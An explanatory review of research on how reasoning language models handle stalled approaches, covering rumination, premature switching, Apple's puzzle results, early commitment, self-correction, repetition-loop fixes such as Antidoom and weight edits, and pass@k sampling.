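A model working through a chain of thought gets no error message, so it has to detect from its own reasoning that an approach isn't working. At ordinary temperatures, most chains on hard problems do not end in a verbatim loop. They contain many phrases such as "alternatively" and "let me try another way", and the question is whether a different approach follows. Most of the evidence comes from open models released in 2025, because researchers can read their full chains of thought.

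### Going back over an old idea

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 400 chains of thought from the full DeepSeek-R1 model. A quarter were about mathematics, and the rest dealt with confusing sentences, harmful requests and questions with unreliable background text. The researchers had GPT-4o divide each chain into stages, using rules and examples they had written, and inspected its labels.

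R1 typically restated the problem, reached a first answer, and then reconsidered that answer in a series of cycles. The first pass was usually the longest. In the later cycles that were also long, R1 tended to break the problem down in a new way and follow that approach to an answer. These long later cycles were most common early in the chain. In the short cycles, R1 either dropped a new idea before finishing it or went back over an old one, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

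In one example from Marjanović and colleagues, R1 had to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. It treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. It then fixed Pierre's seat, put Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and got 240. This method misses the seatings in which Pierre is at one end of the trio, but R1 did not find the omission. In its 13th cycle of reconsideration it got 240 again. In its 20th it fixed Pierre's seat again and got 480. Marjanović and colleagues label the 20th cycle a new approach, though it starts with the same step as the earlier method, so any count of new ideas depends a good deal on who does the labelling.

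They also used a program to measure repetition, calculating the share of five-word sequences that occur more than once and the variety of the vocabulary. On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated more sequences and used less varied words. Neither measure can distinguish a repeated idea from an expression that the solution needs several times. In a preliminary comparison, Qwen3 reasoned much like R1, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had a very different pattern.

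### Leaving an idea too soon

A model can also fail by switching ideas before it has worked any of them out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They used another model to split responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 wherever the approach actually changed. On AIME 2024, wrong responses were on average more than three times as long as correct ones and switched approach about five times as often.

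Hard problems could produce this gap even if switching did no harm, because they cause both more wrong answers and more changes of approach. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows how such comparisons can mislead. An early signal in the chain of thought seemed to predict whether an attempt would succeed, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.50 among attempts at the same problem. Nobody seems to have made the same check for switching.

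Wang, Liu and colleagues tried to show that the abandoned ideas were good. They gave two judge models the problem, the correct answer and one segment of the reasoning, and asked whether the segment could lead to that answer. By this test, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct idea. In one case, the first idea, which took 411 tokens, passed the test, and QwQ then used another 7,270 tokens on 24 other ideas before guessing.

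Judging errors could account for much of the 70% figure, though some abandoned ideas were surely good. Wang, Liu and colleagues checked the judges on 55 segments that had ended in a wrong answer, and the judges wrongly approved 18% of them. If such errors were independent, a response with six useless ideas would have a 70% chance of getting at least one approved.

Interventions give better evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues made QwQ-32B-Preview less likely to use words that signal a switch, and report that its accuracy rose. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on models compressed by storing their parameters at low precision. At full precision, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student made 72 errors on 500 mathematics problems, and in 26% of them it had reached the right answer and then moved away from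 it. At 3-bit precision it made 265 errors, and in 52% of them it had done the same. Penalising 50 words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" shortened the compressed model's reasoning by 28% and raised its accuracy by 6.2 points. Penalising random words had almost no effect in the paper's wider tests. So some changes of direction cause failures, at least in a small model damaged by compression.

But giving up on an idea is often the right decision. *ARBOR* (2026) tracked the branches of reasoning in logic, arithmetic and planning puzzles. Abandoning a branch was associated with 36% lower odds of running out of tokens, while continuing to derive results from a branch the model had already ruled out was associated with 42% higher odds. These are correlations too, but they suggest that what a model does after leaving a branch matters more than how often it leaves one.

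### Searching without a record

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models have no reliable way to keep track of the possibilities they have already tried, as a person might with a list. They call a search systematic if it makes only permitted moves, reaches a solution, and every step either leads to a solution or helps rule something out. They call any other search wandering.

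They illustrate the cost with a tree of yes-or-no decisions, d levels deep, that has m solutions among its endpoints. If q is the chance that the model does not skip a branch it needs, its chance of finding a solution is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95, the formula gives these success rates:

| Depth of the tree | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
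| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

A model that wanders can therefore look almost perfect on shallow problems with many solutions and then fail on deeper ones, even though it searches the same way on both. The formula treats the routes to different solutions as independent, but real solutions often share their early steps, which would make the second column too optimistic.

In one test, models had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 and got 19. It repeated this sum at least twice, with other attempts in between, but eventually found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B alternated between two unfinished expressions about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. Repeating an old attempt wastes effort, but it prevents the model from finding a solution only if the model tries nothing new in between.

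To measure how much of a search space models cover, Lu and colleagues asked six of them to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements. All six, including OpenAI's o3, missed a larger share as the number of orderings rose, and smaller models declined faster. The task demands careful record-keeping, but someone solving a problem usually needs only one solution and can skip most of the space with a good idea of where to look. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a test closer to discovery, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. DeepSeek-R1 came near human performance and repeated old combinations less than ordinary language models did. Compared with people and OpenAI's o1, it tried more new combinations that failed, but not more that worked.

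### Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down on hard problems comes from a team at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
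- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained on R1's outputs, and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 samples per puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Ordinary chat models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed from model to model, accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds of model.

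Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues used simulators to check the intermediate solutions in Claude's reasoning. With up to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early and went on to explore wrong ones. With five to seven, its solutions improved slightly as it continued. With eight or more, they were almost never correct, and when it failed, Claude often settled on an early wrong answer and used its remaining tokens without recovering.

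Critics replied that the puzzles partly tested something other than reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that models have some awareness of how much they can write, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, one short rule generates every move. But the token limit alone cannot explain a failure at eight disks. At roughly ten tokens per move, the 255 moves need about 2,550 tokens, and even a 12-disk solution would fit within the limit of 64,000.

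Slips are a more likely cause. If a model made each move correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish the 31 moves for five disks in 73% of attempts and the 255 moves for eight disks in 8%. For ten disks it would almost never finish. Accuracy would appear to collapse even though the model was equally reliable on each move at every size. This would also fit Apple's finding that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help, because an algorithm doesn't prevent slips in a long list of moves.

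*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting other forms of answer, and a short program that prints the moves would avoid the problem of length. Writing such a program shows that a model knows the method, but it isn't evidence that the model could have found the method itself, because many textbooks include it.

The River Crossing test had a more obvious flaw, because its larger puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that at most five pairs can cross safely in a boat that holds three people, and Apple used that boat with more pairs.

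Failures on the smaller puzzles are harder to dismiss. Three pairs with a boat for two can cross the river in 11 moves, and Apple's researchers replied to critics that models already failed at this size. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would succeed in about 90% of attempts. The puzzle has only 128 arrangements of people and boat, by the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), and many of them break the rules, so a systematic search would fit easily into the token limit. This failure is the best evidence among Apple's results that the models of early 2025 searched badly.

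It is weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer. No one appears to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on the same four puzzles, so neither the collapse nor the puzzle sizes at which it occurred should count as a limit on today's models.

### Holding on to an early conclusion

Models can get stuck on an early mistake in mathematics, much as Claude settles on an early wrong answer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chenkang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined failed solutions to a selected set of competition-style problems. In 89% of the failures, across four models, the chain contained an early mistake that later checks and alternative attempts never revised. The later text could still be internally consistent because it built on the mistake.

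*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a simple explanation. A model makes a first guess and then writes its reasoning with that guess in the context, which makes text that agrees with the guess more probable than text that contradicts it. This account is idealised, but it resembles the feedback behind verbatim loops, except that it reinforces a belief instead of a repeated sentence.

The 89% figure covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often the model recovers from an early mistake. Suppose a model makes an early mistake in 100 chains, corrects it in 80 and fails in the other 20. All 20 failures would contain an uncorrected early mistake, even though the model corrected 80% of its early mistakes.

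Researchers can find when an answer becomes fixed by interrupting a chain of reasoning and measuring which answer the model would give at that point. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer typically changed from a passing guess to a stable, confident one in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Much of the later text on these tasks was therefore not a search for anything new.

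Other measurements show models settling on wrong answers later. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answering questions about images had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint in only 33.8% of its errors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models that answered mathematics problems incorrectly were rarely committed to those answers from the start. The reasoning model in that study moved towards the wrong answer gradually more often than suddenly.

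An answer forced out of a model early in its reasoning can also seem firmer than it is, because it is often a guess that the reasoning does not yet support. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly interrupted two models. When the interruptions gave the same answer early in a chain, that answer was correct only 27.5% of the time. The models were right 85.2% of the time when they finished, so they must have abandoned most of those early wrong answers. Changing the wording of the interruption changed the answer 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain, compared with 16% in the last third.

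### Does reviewing an answer change it?

A model becomes much less likely to change an answer once it has written it out in full. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which predates reasoning models, reported that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse.

Training has since made self-correction far more common. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning and ordinary versions of models from seven families. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3% to 15% of the ordinary models' responses. These figures count responses in which a model wrote a correction, whether or not it changed a wrong answer into a right one.

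The most detailed evidence on this question comes from Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every point where a response reached a possible answer, and human checkers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. Kang and colleagues call the text between one answer and the next a reflection.

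Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection after the first answer used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so they used many of these tokens where reflection was least likely to be needed.

The benefit was larger on harder problems. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell by 3.0 points on the easiest set and 5.8 points on AIME 2025. Their method also leaves out corrections made before the model has an answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Models seem better at correcting a single step than at abandoning a finished answer.

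Training on examples of reflection did not change this. Kang and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on solutions with either one or six successive answers. The longer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all the gain came from better first answers. After a wrong answer, the next one was correct only about 4% to 6% of the time, no matter how many examples of a wrong answer becoming right were in the training data.

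Newer models differ widely in how often they correct their own wrong answers. *AhaPro* (2026) tested several on picture puzzles with Chinese phrases as answers. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of its 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 correct ones to wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 3 of 99 and had no net gain. Results from one kind of puzzle don't establish how the two compare in mathematics, but Qwen's 23% correction rate without outside feedback is well above what the earlier results would suggest.

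### How often the next attempt is new

Nobody seems to have directly counted how many of a stalled model's later attempts differ from all its earlier ones. The best estimate depends on what about an attempt has to be new.

Models often try new approaches, especially early in a chain of reasoning. Without prompting, QwQ went through 25 ideas on one problem, and R1 moved on from its first approach during long cycles of reconsideration. Models also often repeat earlier work. R1 often went back over old ideas in its short cycles, and Claude kept returning to a sum it had already worked out.

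New answers are much rarer, making up under 10% of reflections in the models that Kang and colleagues studied. That figure probably understates how often a stalled model changes its answer, because it includes many reflections on answers that were already correct. It also excludes new methods that lead to an old answer. R1 could have solved the seating problem in two quite different ways and reached 720 both times, and the second solution would have counted only as a confirmation.

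## Does stopping the loops let a model solve harder problems?

A stalled model often repeats old ideas, but this alone does not show that repetition keeps it from the answer. A better test is to remove the loops and measure how much its score improves. Removing a loop helps only if the model would then have reached a correct answer. For example, if loops ruin 20% of a model's responses and it would otherwise have got half of those right, removing every loop raises its score by 10 points, but if it would have got none of them right, its score stays the same.

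Researchers have tried to stop the loops by penalising repeated words, retraining models, and directly changing a few of their parameters. They used these methods only on open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about frontier models.

### Penalising repeated words

A repetition penalty is the simplest remedy because it needs no training. In the usual version, the decoder divides a token's positive score by a fixed number if the token has already appeared. Suppose the correct next token in a program is a repeat with a score of 12, and the best alternative has 10. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the 12 to 10.4, so greedy decoding still picks the correct token. A penalty of 1.30 lowers it to 9.2, so greedy decoding picks the wrong one. The decoder applies the same penalty whether the repetition is a loop or a necessary part of the answer.

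Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, saw this happen in Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. Penalties of 1.15 or more reduced repetition in several cases, but at 1.30 the E4B model could no longer reliably write a program in Rust. In 22 of 30 attempts at one prompt, it ran to the maximum length while its syntax got steadily worse. After several uses of `writeln!`, a Rust command that prints a line, the model switched to `writable!`, which does not exist. It also began to garble refusals, writing "I cannot help with thus".

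A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code, and the 31-billion-parameter model had no such trouble in the Rust tests. A mild penalty may therefore be safe for some models and tasks, but one strong enough to break a persistent loop can also damage answers that need repetition.

### Training on the token that starts a loop

Liquid AI, a company that makes small language models, developed a more selective method called Antidoom. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, describes the steps:

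1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at a low temperature.
2. A program looks for any passage that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters.
3. The program finds the first token of the first repeat. In "So x must be even. So x must be even…", this is the second "So".
4. It collects up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely at that point.
5. Training makes the alternatives more probable and the loop-starting token less probable, at that one position.

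The training lets the scores of these few tokens change fairly freely and keeps the rest close to their original values. It also limits how often tokens that commonly cause loops, such as "Wait" and "So", appear in the training examples, because suppressing them too strongly damages reasoning.

The loop rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores rose for both models. The training examples contain no solutions, only single words that the model was already likely to produce, so Liquid AI concludes that the model learned nothing new about mathematics or code but could now reach answers that loops had cut off.

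This benefit also can't exceed the drop in the loop rate. The first model's rate fell by 8.8 percentage points, so finishing those responses could add at most 8.8 points to its score on the same prompts, even if all of them were correct.

Removing the loops also changed the best temperature. Before the training, scores rose with temperature as loops became rarer. Afterwards, both models did best close to greedy decoding and worse near temperature 1. Some of the apparent benefit of exploring at high temperature may therefore have come from avoiding loops. This agrees with the synthetic graph task, where a higher temperature gave the model more tries without improving its choices. But these scores measure how often a single answer is right, and the best temperature for finding a rare solution in many attempts may be different.

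Liquid AI was reporting on its own method, but Lazaridis and colleagues have since tested it independently. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 20,000 examples and gave it 400 new prompts. Liquid AI's detector found loops in 181 outputs before the training and in none afterward. Yet 113 of those 181 outputs still ran to the token limit after the training, though without detectable repetition. A higher limit might have let some of them finish. Across all 400 prompts, the number of outputs that ended naturally rose from 95 to 189.

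Lazaridis and colleagues also found that accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed about the same, whereas Liquid AI reports a marked improvement. The difference may come from how often the model looped on each set of tests, since stopping loops can fix few answers if the model rarely loops.

Both groups found that training for too long harms the model. In the independent test, a model trained on the full set of examples still looped on 23 to 26 of the 400 prompts, depending on the detector, and did much worse on six of the seven benchmarks. The method also gave no net improvement on Gemma's E4B model, for which it produced only 2,080 training examples. Liquid AI adds that suppressing one set of loops can expose others, so a model may need several rounds, much as LoopGuard had to intervene repeatedly in a single response.

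Developers can also discourage loops during a model's main training. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) gives the loop rate of a 1.2-billion-parameter model after four successive stages:

| Training stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which includes reasoning examples | 15.74% |
| Imitation of written reasoning | 14.98% |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 4.32% |
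| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.36% |

Imitation training hardly changed how often the model looped. In the third stage, the developers drew six answers to each prompt and, if any looped, used a looping one as the rejected example. In the last stage, which trained the model on feedback from a program that checks answers, they also penalised repeated word sequences early on. Each stage taught the model other things too, so these figures show that training can remove loops, but they don't measure how many more correct answers the model gives as a result.

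### When the model is missing a fact

If a model loops because it lacks the knowledge to continue, stopping the loop should not help it. Lazaridis and colleagues came close to testing this in their Gemma 4 experiments, which asked four models for long factual lists, such as the episodes of a television series, the first 151 Pokémon or the 88 official constellations. The smallest model, E2B, gave mostly correct names for the first 47 constellations, then wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88.

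Volans is a real constellation. The entry before it was Virgo, so the model had apparently reached the end of the alphabet after leaving out about 40 names. The numbered format still required 40 more entries, but only Vulpecula comes after Volans alphabetically.

To find parts of the model that sustain such loops, Lazaridis and colleagues switched off one layer at a time and measured how the probability of the repeated token changed. They then ranked the neurons in promising layers, changed the highest-ranked ones, and tested each change on complete lists. In E2B, reversing the effect of a single neuron eliminated the loops on the prompts used to choose it. Changing two neurons did the same with less harm to benchmark scores, so they chose that edit. When they later tried the single-neuron edit on new outputs, it only reduced the number that looped from 6 to 4 out of 96.

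The main test used new random seeds and six new prompts. Four were rewordings of prompts that had caused loops, and two asked for the US states and the chemical elements. Across the four models, the number of outputs with detected loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384.

| Model | What the edit changed | Loops in 96 outputs, before and after | Share of the correct list the model named, before and after |
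|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6, then 1 | 79.5%, then 69.5% |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18, then 2 | 88.2%, then 89.3% |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9, then 6 | 99.2%, then 99.0% |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13, then 3 | 90.8%, then 91.1% |

An expert is one of many small subnetworks in the 26B model, which sends each token through only a few of them. The result for this model could be due to chance, and random edits of the same size did about as well. All the loops occurred on the four reworded prompts, both before and after the edits. The test therefore shows that the edits reduced a familiar failure, but not that they would reduce loops in other tasks.

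The share of correct items, in the last column, is more relevant to ability. It hardly changed in three of the models and fell by 10 points in E2B. Removing the repetition did not help the models produce the missing names. This fits the earlier finding by Ivgi and colleagues that when models lacked the facts for a list, raising the temperature replaced repeats with invented answers.

When allowed 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models kept correcting themselves instead of repeating a phrase exactly. One spent thousands of tokens trying to name the sixth episode of *The Wire*. It proposed "The Detail", which is the second episode, rejected it, remarked that it was looping, and started again. The edits had mostly turned verbatim loops into semantic ones, which the detector does not count.

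Lazaridis and colleagues also tried suppressing the experts associated with self-correction in the 26B model. This eliminated the exact loops late in its responses, but the model began to fail on prompts it had handled well. Some of the components that make a model keep returning to a doubtful fact may also help it check its work.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

The largest reported gain from removing loops came in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 0.8 billion parameters, better at mathematics. Astra could run code and inspect Qwen's parameters, but could not train Qwen. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible issue.

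Astra changed 0.016% of the parameters. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text reasoned productively and the other repeated itself.
2. It ran the texts through Qwen and recorded the model's internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers for each token. Subtracting the average state in the productive texts from the average in the looping ones gave a "loop direction".
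3. In each of two layers, it picked the 64 neurons that pushed the state furthest in this direction on looping text. It changed their output so that they pushed the opposite way, five times as hard.

Accuracy depended on the direction of the edit. On practice problems, it was about 9% without an edit, 12.5% with an edit along a random direction and 55% with the final version of the edit.

The gain closely followed the loss of loops. Astra could test its ideas by running Qwen on batches of text, and Takehi and colleagues repeated the experiment with different limits on the number of these runs. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) gives the results:

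| Test runs allowed | Answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 93.0% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 12.3% |
| 25 | 86.4% | 14.1% |
| 50 | 33.1% | 48.1% |

Between the first and last rows, the share of unfinished answers fell by 60 points and the score rose by 40, so roughly two-thirds of the recovered answers were correct. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra was run only once at each limit, so another run might have given a different result.

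Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. This suggests that Astra could remove an obstacle such as looping but could not add mathematical skill. However, Gemma is about a third of Qwen's size, so it may have had less latent ability for the edits to bring out.

### The same model with thinking switched off

Qwen3.5-0.8B can also answer without a long chain of thought, and this is its default setting. Its developers warn that the thinking mode is prone to loops. An independent re-run, described by Novaknown, first reproduced the original result, with a score of 7.2% for the unedited model. With thinking switched off and the same token limit, the unedited model scored 44.0% to 51.7%, depending on how one counts correct answers. Only 6 of 2,000 answers ran out of space, compared with about 1,860 when thinking was on.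 (With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the score without thinking fell to 30.0%.)

So the unedited model could already do about as well as the edited one. A replication by Jonathan Coletti tested all four combinations on MATH-500:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited by Astra | 50.2% | 43.6% |

If the edit had made Qwen better at mathematics in general, it should have raised the score both with thinking on and with thinking off. With thinking off, where there were few loops to remove, the score fell by 2.2 points. Takehi and colleagues say that the edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. They defend the comparison because switching thinking off avoids the fault without repairing it. This is a fair point for anyone who needs the long reasoning, but the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% still does not measure new skill. Goedecke (2026), in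 *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, likewise describes Qwen as a model with a looping problem, not one that was bad at mathematics.

The repair does not need a frontier model. Barry kept Astra's layers and loop direction but used a standard optimisation method to choose how much to change each neuron. His version scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test, and changed about an eighth as many parameters.

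Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used ordinary training to change only a small number of a model's parameters. The training examples were the model's own correct answers to other problems, written with thinking off. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4% with thinking on. Changing 140 parameters raised this to 39.0%, and changing 139,750 raised it to 45.5%. With thinking off, the unedited model scored 41.0%, and the edited versions scored about the same. Syed concludes that the edits make the thinking mode usable but add little reasoning ability.

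The unedited model scored 15.4% even though only one or two of its 500 answers finished, so it must have written most of its correct answers somewhere in the reasoning and then kept going, as the Phi-4 models did on easy problems. Syed also tested whether the unedited model would stop once the work was done. Given reasoning that an edited model had completed, it would have stopped at the same place in 94% of cases, but it rarely got to that point by itself.

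The effect of the repair also depended on the kind of task. The edit to 139,750 parameters raised the score on grade-school word problems from 13.6% to 56.1%, although the training had not included them. It left more answers unfinished on a set of programming problems and did not improve the score there.

### Does finishing more answers add ability?

The best evidence for a gain beyond the thinking-off score comes from combining the two edits. Syed added the 139,750-parameter edit to Astra's at half strength and gave the model 32,768 tokens per answer. The scores below count only finished answers.

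| Version, with thinking on | MATH-500 score | Answers that hit the limit | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's edit at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Both | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

The combined version scored about 10 points above the unedited model's best score with thinking off. Syed chose the half-strength setting after comparing three options on the same test problems, which may have inflated the result slightly, but the quarter-strength setting also reached 59.8%.

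Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning itself and that the second edit makes the model stop when it has finished. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that long reasoning was always better than short answers on some problems but loops hid the advantage. With both edits, the model finished 24 more answers in every 100 than with Astra's edit alone, and got 10 more right. That is a success rate of about 42% on the extra answers, compared with two-thirds on the answers that Astra's edit first recovered. We would expect this drop if easier problems are recovered first, although the combined edit also changes answers that would have finished anyway.

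Either way, the repaired model solved problems in one attempt that the unedited model usually missed when it answered directly. In this sense, removing loops did let it solve harder problems. But the unedited model might also have been able to solve them occasionally. A single score barely distinguishes a problem that the model solves once in 20 attempts from one it never solves. Sampling many answers to each problem from the unedited model, with thinking turned off, would separate these cases. If those answers already included the extra solutions, the edits made rare answers common. If hundreds of attempts never produced them, finishing a long chain of thought would have let the model solve problems that it does not solve by answering directly.

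## Do more attempts and more training reach new solutions?

A completed attempt is useful only if it has some chance of being right. When that chance is small, a user can run the model again, and a developer can train it on the attempts that succeed, but neither helps if no attempt ever contains a solution.

### The chance of success in k attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

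pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A few hundred attempts are therefore likely to solve a problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt, provided there is a way to recognise the correct solution. If the chance is zero, the problem stays unsolved at any k. In practice, the last two rows are hard to tell apart. Exact zeros can arise under nucleus sampling, which many of the experiments below used.

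Researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups of 3 attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula gives 49%, but this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

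When k equals n, as it often does at the right-hand end of published curves, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. A problem with a 1% chance of being solved on each attempt would still go unsolved in 256 attempts about 8% of the time, so a problem that such studies count as unsolved may be one the model can occasionally solve.

### When fresh attempts fail alike

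Chen, Xu and colleagues drew 24 attempts at each problem from two open models and found that independent attempts often ended in the same wrong answer, both on MATH-500 and on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. On the harder programming problems of LiveCodeBench, 62% of Qwen3-8B's failures and 41% of Olmo-3-7B's repeated an earlier failure.

This agreement does not lower pass@k, because the formula depends only on how often attempts are correct. But it does mean that remembering failures could help. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 5% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 60%. Ruling out that wrong answer, while keeping the other answers in proportion, would raise the model's chance of being right to 12.5%.

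Chen, Xu and colleagues tried to get this benefit with a method called LEAF, short for Learning from Earlier Attempts and Feedback:

1. The context holds the problem, the last 2,000 tokens of the model's previous response, and the verifier's feedback. In mathematics the feedback is only a verdict. In programming it includes error messages or failed tests.
2. The model writes a corrected answer, which replaces the old one in the memory after the verifier has checked it.
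3. Every five attempts, the program clears the memory. The model drafts an answer from the bare problem and revises it once without feedback, and only the revision goes to the verifier.

LEAF raised the share of problems solved from 77.4% to 80.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.2% to 84.5% for Olmo-3-7B, using 24 checks per problem on four sets of mathematics, programming and science problems. It matched the final score of independent sampling with about a quarter of the checks, but its full run used 1.7 to 1.9 times as much computation.

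The restarts matter because the memory can also keep the model on one approach. Without them, a larger share of attempts were correct, but the model solved fewer problems overall. It solved the most problems when restarted every two attempts, though its average accuracy was about 1.5 points lower and it used much more computing time.

LEAF's results also help explain why feedback seems to reduce repetition in these models, whereas Gumaan found that failure records encourage it in much smaller ones. The earlier finding that feedback reduces repetition compares two contexts that both contain the old answer. The next table adds how often fresh attempts, made without the old answer in context, happen to give the same wrong answer. Some of those rates are ranges because the two conditions produced slightly different sets of wrong answers.

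| Model and test | Fresh attempts | Old answer with feedback | Old answer without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 17% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 23–30% | 42% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP+ | 38–41% | 55% | 85% |
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 21–24% | 56% | 65% |
| Olmo-3-7B, LiveCodeBench | 10–11% | 27% | 47% |
| Olmo-3-7B, MBPP+ | 38–45% | 36% | 79% |

Models of both sizes were more likely to repeat an old answer when they could see it, even with feedback, in every row but the last. Feedback undid much of this effect only in the larger models, most of all when it included which test had failed.

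On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B repeated its last wrong answer about 52% of the time when it could see the answer and the verdict, but 12% when it could see only the verdict. It solved the problem 31% of the time with the answer in view and 53% without it. On programming problems, the old attempt was more useful because the model could edit it. Both models solved a smaller share of problems overall when the attempt was removed from memory.

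### Sameness across samples and across models

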